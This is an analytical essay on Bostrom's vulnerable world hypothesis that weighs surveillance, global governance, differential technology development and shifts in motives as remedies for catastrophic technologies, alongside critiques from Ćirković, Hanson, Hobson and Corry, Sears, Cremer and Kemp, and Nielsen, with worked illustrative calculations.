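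Protective technologies also need funding, and Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A company that sells air filters can charge a building's owner, but not everyone across town who avoids an infection as a result. One standard remedy is to tax an activity according to the harm it does to others, and Nielsen wonders about an "AI danger tax" of this kind. The tax would be difficult to set because the worst harms lie in the future and the same AI models may bring large benefits that their makers don't capture. He says that neither Bostrom nor Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has solved the problem of getting markets to favour protective technology.

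Buterin's version of differential development is called d/acc, short for decentralized, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argued that people must deliberately choose which technologies to develop because the pursuit of profit won't lead to the right ones. By January 2025 he no longer thought speeding up the good ones was enough. Coinlive reported that he wanted legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a hardware mechanism for a worldwide "soft pause".

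Buterin's latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), is about who should hold the power that a technological lead brings. He criticises a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C", in which the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead, stop just before their systems become dangerously powerful, and spend their lead making them safe. They release the result at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Plan C is a form of differential development, since it aims to produce safe AI before anyone else gets the dangerous kind. Buterin objects that anyone convinced of their own good intentions could justify racing in the same way, and that in practice the plan amounts to an openly domineering one. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he would rely instead on open access to models, distributed defences,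 cryptographic checks and international oversight.

Buterin and Bostrom both want defences to come first, but Buterin mainly worries about a few people controlling a powerful technology, while Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability arises because too many people can use one. Open access to AI models could strengthen defenders in thousands of places, but it would also give the apocalyptic residual access. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on whether defence is easier than attack, and nobody can answer that for technologies in general.

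### Changing motives

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so a technology that lets each user kill a million people may be about as likely as one that lets each user kill ten million, a hundred million or a billion. In the worst of these cases, one attacker is enough, so it hardly matters whether there are thousands of others.

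A calculation with illustrative numbers gives the same answer. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale starting from one, so that a number between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The chance that a group of size R is large enough is then proportional to log R. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, R is 8,000, and halving it reduces the risk by log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8 per cent. Removing 90 per cent of the group would reduce the risk by 26 per cent, and removing 99 per cent would roughly halve it. The result depends on the assumed spread. If a particular weapon were known to require 5,000 attackers, cutting their number from 8,000 to 4,000 would eliminate the danger.

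Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who these people are or what made them that way. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes many of them, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character isn't evidence about real terrorists, though there are already enough other reasons to oppose totalitarianism. Even if Ćirković is right and opposing totalitarianism prevented nine out of ten such people from becoming dangerous, most of the risk in the calculation above would remain.

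Changing motives looks more useful where only a few people or governments have the dangerous capability. Winning over a few governments is hard, but easier than winning over every potential mass murderer. If a new biological weapon could at first be made only in one type of laboratory, carefully screening staff might protect the world for several years. Bostrom also thinks that "safe first strike", his example of a Type-2a vulnerability, would be much less alarming if the rival states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

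Type-2b vulnerabilities involve very large numbers of ordinary people. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a certain share of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people, judging by how little most people give to global charity. He admits that they might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than they do to help. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt half of them, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent.

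### Preventive policing

More familiar precautions do not provide general protection either. In the easy-nukes story, secrecy and bans on materials both failed. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, even if they are certain to be caught. A cautious laboratory may avoid an accident, but it cannot stop a reckless laboratory elsewhere from causing one.

Bostrom concludes that, for a Type-1 vulnerability, states would need to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring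 station", where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take off their tags only where there are enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and the officers are themselves monitored by both software and people.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used. The passage describes what very intensive surveillance might look like, but he never proposes building it in that form.

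Bostrom argues that such monitoring may soon be affordable. If the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, he writes, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. In 2019 that was true only if GDP was measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 0.8 per cent of world GDP on that measure and 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Economic growth has since brought the market-rate figure down to about 1 per cent. However, the $140 is hypothetical, and Bostrom does not estimate the actual cost. In many poor countries $140 is more than a tenth of annual output per person, so richer countries would probably have to pay for much of the system.

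Reliability is a harder problem than cost. Suppose 8,000 people each try to destroy a city and the police stop 99 per cent of them, so that eighty cities are lost. The deaths would probably fall well short of Bostrom's threshold, though the economic damage might still meet his threshold for economic loss. But if any single attack could ruin civilization, stopping 99 per cent would be practically useless, and even stopping 99.99 per cent would leave a 55 per cent chance that at least one attacker succeeded. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, the police would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

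These figures assume that each attempt is independent and that attackers don't learn from one another which places the cameras miss. Some attacks would be easier to stop. If each one needed a team of five working for a year, as in "moderately easy bio-doom", 8,000 people could make at most 1,600 attempts at a time, and the permitted failure rate would rise to one in 160,000. The team's work would also give the police far more to notice than one person working in a kitchen for an afternoon. Bostrom says that success would depend on how long the preparations took, how visible they were, and whether they looked different from things that people should be free to do. The last condition is hard to meet in biology, where dangerous and legitimate work can use the same equipment. Even so, he thinks a state that made full use of today's technology could plausibly deal with a considerable part of the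 Type-1 problem.

Bostrom also mentions locking people up in advance on weak evidence. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, a frightened public would probably strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he doesn't say they would be right. With 8,000 plotters, that ratio would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

### Global governance

Surveillance does little about a Type-2a vulnerability, because the danger comes from states themselves. A government that controls everything within its borders can still launch a first strike. Bostrom suggests that stronger internal control might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better monitoring could make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it at least as plausible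 that the overall effect would be harmful.

Bostrom says that "safe first strike" becomes trivial to solve with effective global governance. A world authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons. It would then carry out whatever inspections were needed to stop anyone rebuilding them, or keep some weapons itself as protection against states that cheated. The solution is trivial only because Bostrom assumes an authority that nuclear powers would obey. States that feared a first strike would have strong reasons to keep their weapons until they trusted such an authority.

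Some vulnerabilities require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that would kill billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country is otherwise well governed and refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. Other states would need some way to make it comply. In a Type-2b case such as "worse global warming", the police would not have to stop every polluter beforehand, because emissions build up slowly and a few offenders would do little harm. But governments would still have to agree on limits, and each would be tempted to leave the cuts to the others.

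Neither policing nor global governance deals directly with a Type-0 vulnerability, in which even well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology because they misjudge its danger. Bostrom therefore says that the two together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities.

Bostrom does not judge all the options by the same standard. He rejects halting technological development partly because it is unrealistic, but he judges policing and global governance mainly by what they could do if they existed, and says he will have little to say about the difficulties of creating them. An authority that could make every country monitor its citizens could presumably also make every country ban a dangerous line of research. Bostrom also wants global institutions to be able to regulate the development of potential black balls. Strong governance would therefore make restrictions on technology far more practical,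 and might reduce the need to watch everybody.

The global governance Bostrom has in mind must prevent wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst environmental disasters, but it need not make states cooperate on trade or anything else. It need not be a world government, either. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, Bostrom writes, it would "theoretically" be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. The hypothesis also doesn't require the means to be fully legitimate. Bostrom is stating the minimum that stabilization requires, not recommending that any country rule the others.

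### Where Bostrom would start

Bostrom's practical advice is much more modest than the Panopticon. He suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, and most of his examples come from biotechnology. Governments could track important materials and equipment, monitor certain laboratories, and require background checks for the people who work there. Suppliers could check their customers more carefully. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine that makes it. Bostrom would also like better protection for whistleblowers and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. He adds that research funders should ask whether a project's findings would reduce the skill a future bioterrorist needs.

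Bostrom warns that such measures would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. Even the modest ones would work better with international agreement. The United States already vets people who handle dangerous pathogens, but he points out that without global coordination, a would-be attacker can look for a country with laxer rules. Existing controls also focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although the knowledge and equipment needed to make them are increasingly the greater worry.

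## Would surveillance and stronger global governance make civilization safer?

Bostrom accepts that both of his general remedies could do great harm. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and it could let an intolerant majority impose its views on people who now escape notice. People who think everything they say is on the record might become guarded and conventional. Global governance would create a single point of failure. Today one country can try a policy that others reject, and the rest can see how it turns out. If followers of a harmful ideology took control of the only government, they might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way.

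He also mentions benefits unrelated to black balls, including less crime, milder punishments, fewer ordinary wars and lower military spending. But he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason in favour of both remedies, and that other reasons may outweigh it.

Suppose, as a rough illustration that is not Bostrom's, that civilization faces a 10 per cent risk of devastation this century, and that surveillance and stronger global governance would together halve it. If a permanent world tyranny would be as bad as devastation, these remedies would be worth having only if they raised the risk of tyranny by less than 5 percentage points, even ignoring their other harms. If tyranny would be ten times as bad, the limit falls to half a point. Tyranny could well be worse, because civilization might recover from losing 15 per cent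 of its people, but by definition it would not recover from a permanent tyranny.

### Building the system before the threat appears

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the surveillance system after a dangerous technology comes into view. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a result in *Science*, and a blogger then explaining, to attract readers, how anyone could use it for mass destruction. There might be only days or even hours of warning, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

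International agreements are also slow. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms in that time. He adds that the warning time could even be negative, since governments might be unable to explain a threat publicly without teaching people how to carry it out.

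Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity for intrusive surveillance early and leaving most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could misuse them.

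A surveillance system kept on standby also protects less than the argument suggests. It detects nothing while it is off, so it helps only if officials notice the danger before an attacker acts. In the blogger example, they would have to read the post, understand it and switch on the cameras within hours. Standby is most useful when there is too little warning to build a system but enough to activate one. Stopping an attack that comes without warning would require a system that is already running.

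The capacity for mass surveillance may develop even if nobody builds it to make civilization safer. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that societies might drift into near-total monitoring because each step was convenient. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay about AI, predicts much more recording of information, more processing of it, and more sophisticated interpretation. The essay starts from a dispute in which Anthropic angered the US Department of War by ruling out domestic bulk surveillance.

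### Does Bostrom advocate surveillance?

When Bostrom presented his paper at a TED conference in Vancouver, Futurism's *Big Brother* reported that he argued mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to stop a technology from destroying humanity. Some academics read him similarly. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) write that he advocates "extensive exceptional measures" and call his hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead.

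Bostrom says that civilization would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with a certain kind of black ball, but he leaves open whether any such black ball exists. He calls the hypothesis a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that counts in favour but doesn't settle the matter. Ćirković, who otherwise criticizes the remedies, thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstood how conditional his argument is. On Ćirković's reading, the totalitarian potential of Bostrom's measures rises only in proportion to the threat.

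Bostrom returned to the subject with van der Merwe in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. They admit that "none of this seems very appealing" and again decline to judge the balance. They define effective global governance as a world order with one decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation, and take no stand on which is best. But they close by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation".

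Critics often quote that sentence, and they have a point about emphasis. Bostrom published the original paper in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications at the top, and devoted far more space to what surveillance could prevent than to the damage it could do. The timing argument also weakens the protection he gets from the condition "only if the world is vulnerable," because a government that must build the system before anyone knows whether it will be needed cannot check that condition first. Still, he recommends giving more weight to one argument for surveillance, not building the High-tech Panopticon, and he acknowledges that he has not weighed that argument against the others.

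### The search for new downsides

Bostrom says little about the dangers of his remedies, partly because they are "already rather well known". Hanson objects that the ordinary advantages of governance are well known too. Bostrom looked for an advantage that people had overlooked, and Hanson thinks somebody should look just as hard for disadvantages they have missed.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the harm that a measure against a catastrophe can itself do. Their example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long, the warming it had masked would arrive all at once. Surveillance could create a similar risk. Bostrom writes that effective policing and global governance would make it safe to go on developing technology even in a vulnerable world. If people did so for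 fifty years and a coup or a cyberattack then disabled the monitoring, they would be exposed to every dangerous invention of those years at once, with no experience of living without protection.

Bostrom concedes in a note that either surveillance or stronger global governance could leave civilization more vulnerable overall. For example, leaders with great powers of surveillance might make more foolish decisions and so be more likely to accidentally cause a Type-0 disaster.

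Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers use the saying to warn against designing a rule around an extreme case, and he suspects that the same applies to planning for unlikely catastrophes. Both sides can imagine extreme scenarios, such as a plague that only a world government could stop or a world government that never ends, and nobody has a good way of weighing them against each other. Bostrom could fairly answer that ignoring extreme cases would mean ignoring the only ones his hypothesis is about, but we would still not know how to weigh them. Hanson would prefer to improve the quality of governance first, so that people can get more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the poor response to early fears about nanotechnology.

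### Abuse and permanent control

In principle, the hypothesis supports stronger policing only against acts that almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. But a camera that can recognize bomb-making in a kitchen can also record a political meeting there. Almost everyone breaks some minor law, so officials with a complete record could prosecute their opponents, perhaps legally, while overlooking the same offences by their friends.

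Bostrom replies that a well-intentioned project could still reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because a government that builds a careful system in calm times may pre-empt a worse one that frightened leaders would build in a crisis. It is plausible that leaders would react to a crisis this way. *The Buckling World Hypothesis* points to the mass surveillance and the "war on terror" that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggests that governments may react similarly to larger threats.

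However, leaders frightened enough to build a bad system from nothing would also be frightened enough to remove the safeguards from a good one, and starting with the good one would save them years of work. Bostrom's reply holds only if safeguards created in calm times survive an emergency, and he gives no evidence that they do. He also argues that general protection might be worth some added risk of totalitarianism. That may be true, but it depends on the sizes of that risk and the risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows either.

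The worst form of abuse would itself be a catastrophe. In another note, Bostrom describes rulers who would kill a very large share of their own people to keep power or gain resources. Today such a massacre would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but an AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. He takes some comfort in thinking that rulers with such machines would also have less to gain from killing, because they would already be secure and rich.

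### Could surveillance defeat itself?

Ćirković thinks his "Ye Wenjie effect", in which totalitarianism radicalizes people, could start a vicious circle. Governments gradually extend surveillance to stop the apocalyptic residual. The resulting oppression turns more people against humanity, so the residual grows, and governments respond with still more surveillance. He would try to break the circle by deradicalizing people. He hopes this would be easier with those who began by opposing a totalitarian government, since their opposition suggests an underlying moral sense.

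He offers no figures for the size of the effect, but how much it would matter depends on the quality of policing. Without surveillance, it might matter little. The assumption under which halving the residual cuts the risk by only about 8 per cent also implies that doubling it raises the risk by only about 8 per cent. With near-perfect policing, the number of attackers matters much more. If the police are just good enough to hold the total risk from 8,000 attackers to 1 per cent, twice as many attackers would raise it to 2 per cent, and ten times as many to nearly 10 per cent. Civilization would still be far better protected from attacks with surveillance than without it, unless the extra attackers also learned to evade it. The circle therefore makes Bostrom's remedy less effective but doesn't show that it would fail.

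Surveillance could also change where the danger comes from, because someone who can no longer prepare an attack unnoticed has a strong reason to seek a job inside the monitoring system. If the public believed the system was nearly perfect, governments might also spend less on vaccines, protective equipment and recovery plans, which would make any failure much worse.

### Whose security?

The political scientist Nathan Sears also thought existing security policy was inadequate, but his proposal was quite different from universal surveillance. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) argued that treating man-made threats to human survival as matters of national security could make them worse, and that policy should protect humankind instead of individual states. His framework relies on both states and global institutions to pursue mutual restraint and resilience, and to plan generations ahead.

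Hobson and Corry's essay, which shares its main title with his, is a response to it. They welcome his attempt to define security but doubt that the concept can simply be moved from the state to the species. They start from securitization theory, which holds that leaders can justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. A threat, such as an approaching army, is direct and looming, and people can tell when it has passed, whereas a risk is more distant and uncertain. If governments treat risks as threats, the exceptional measures may spread and never end.

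Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for humanity. Powerful people have often excluded others from humanity as "savages", and states have justified wars in humanity's name. They fear that in practice "a global security elite" would pursue existential security, extending existing international hierarchies and passing off the interests of the dominant states as everyone's.

None of this makes a black ball less likely, and an engineered pandemic would kill people regardless of who had defined humanity. But the objection is a strong one against Bostrom's remark that a sufficiently dominant superpower could, in theory, stabilize the world alone. That country would decide what counted as an emergency and whom to restrain, and nobody could overrule it. Mutual restraint avoids this problem and suits a Type-2a vulnerability, where a few governments threaten one another. It helps much less with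 a Type-1 vulnerability, because the apocalyptic residual has no reason to keep a bargain. Resilience could help there if people can limit the damage from each attack.

Cremer and Kemp would give the public more say in which risks are worth taking, partly because they think researchers in this field come from a narrow and unrepresentative group. Open debate is harder, though, when explaining a danger would help people cause it. Cremer and Kemp also think the field gives up too easily on banning technologies. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. Such a ban requires watching governments and large programmes, which is far less intrusive than watching everyone, but it would not be enough for a weapon that one person could make at home.

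### False alarms

Any system that watches everyone will wrongly suspect many people, because plotters are so rare. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. The frightened public that Bostrom imagines would accept 100 innocent prisoners per plotter, but even that ratio would require the software to wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Among people just over that threshold, about 99 in 100 would never have tried.

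In the High-tech Panopticon, an officer checks each flagged recording before anyone is sent to prison. If the software produced 8 million false alarms a day and each took five minutes to check, about 83,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all, which is not many for the whole world. Bostrom suggests that citizens could do the checking instead. The system would send an anonymized recording to 100 people chosen at random, and pass it to the authorities if at least 10 of them thought it needed investigation. If each reviewer independently had a 5 per cent chance of misjudging an innocent recording, about 3 per cent of innocent recordings would reach the authorities, rising to more than half if the chance were 10 per cent. After an attack that destroyed a city, reviewers would probably all become more suspicious at once.

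Reducing one kind of error, missing an attacker or detaining an innocent person, usually increases the other. If a single attack could ruin civilization, the police would need to catch almost every attacker, so they would have to act on very weak evidence. They would therefore detain the largest number of innocent people in exactly the cases where Bostrom's argument for surveillance is strongest. He mentions two milder measures: keeping weak suspects away from dangerous equipment, and making only people on a watchlist wear the tags. Both would reduce the harm to someone wrongly suspected. But a watchlist does not stop an attacker whom nobody suspected, and restricting equipment does not help if a weapon can be made from glass, metal and a battery.

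### Can better design escape the dilemma?

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to guard against the abuse of surveillance. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both highly effective and resistant to misuse.

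Parts of this already work on a small scale. An airport scanner lets staff search only the bags that look suspicious, so most passengers keep their belongings private. Cryptographers have devised a way for police to compare encrypted lists of the phones near several crime scenes and learn only which numbers appear on all of them. But in both cases, the staff or police know in advance what they are looking for. General protection against black balls would require recognizing preparations for a new kind of attack, possibly one that uses ordinary materials. Limiting what a system collects is much harder when nobody knows in advance which information will matter.

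If several parties must all give permission, one honest official can block an abuse, but one corrupt or mistaken official can also block a response needed within hours. Letting a majority decide would reduce that danger but make it easier for a government to capture the system. Bostrom acknowledges that people might subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, or discover flaws only after it had run normally for some time. Even a system that worked perfectly might encourage other governments to copy the surveillance without the democratic safeguards. Its designers have yet to show that the protections would hold against a government that controls the courts, the police and the engineers.

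Nielsen sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while preserving liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they are possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He offers this as a counterpart to provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if good actors built the AI, whereas surveillance could also stop bad actors.

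He is hopeful because nobody has seriously tried. Most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and have put the regime's interests first, so he expects some large improvements to be easy. He does not propose the technology companies or the US National Security Agency as models, but he is struck by how little harm they seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen.

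The comparison with Apple is less reassuring than it looks, because a system for preventing catastrophes would need police with the power to arrest people, which Apple lacks. Nielsen's other example is Signal, a messaging app whose designers put users first. But it protects users largely by making their messages unreadable to anyone else, which is the opposite of what a detection system needs. His reasons for hope are also in some tension, because he says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes it useful for prevention, but he counts the lack of competition among the faults that designers could correct.

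Nielsen says developing such a system would take extensive further work. It would need a definition of "beneficial" that people with very different politics could accept, and a way for outsiders to verify that the operators followed it. It would also have to catch real attempts at mass destruction, which are so rare that the operators could run it for decades without learning whether it works.
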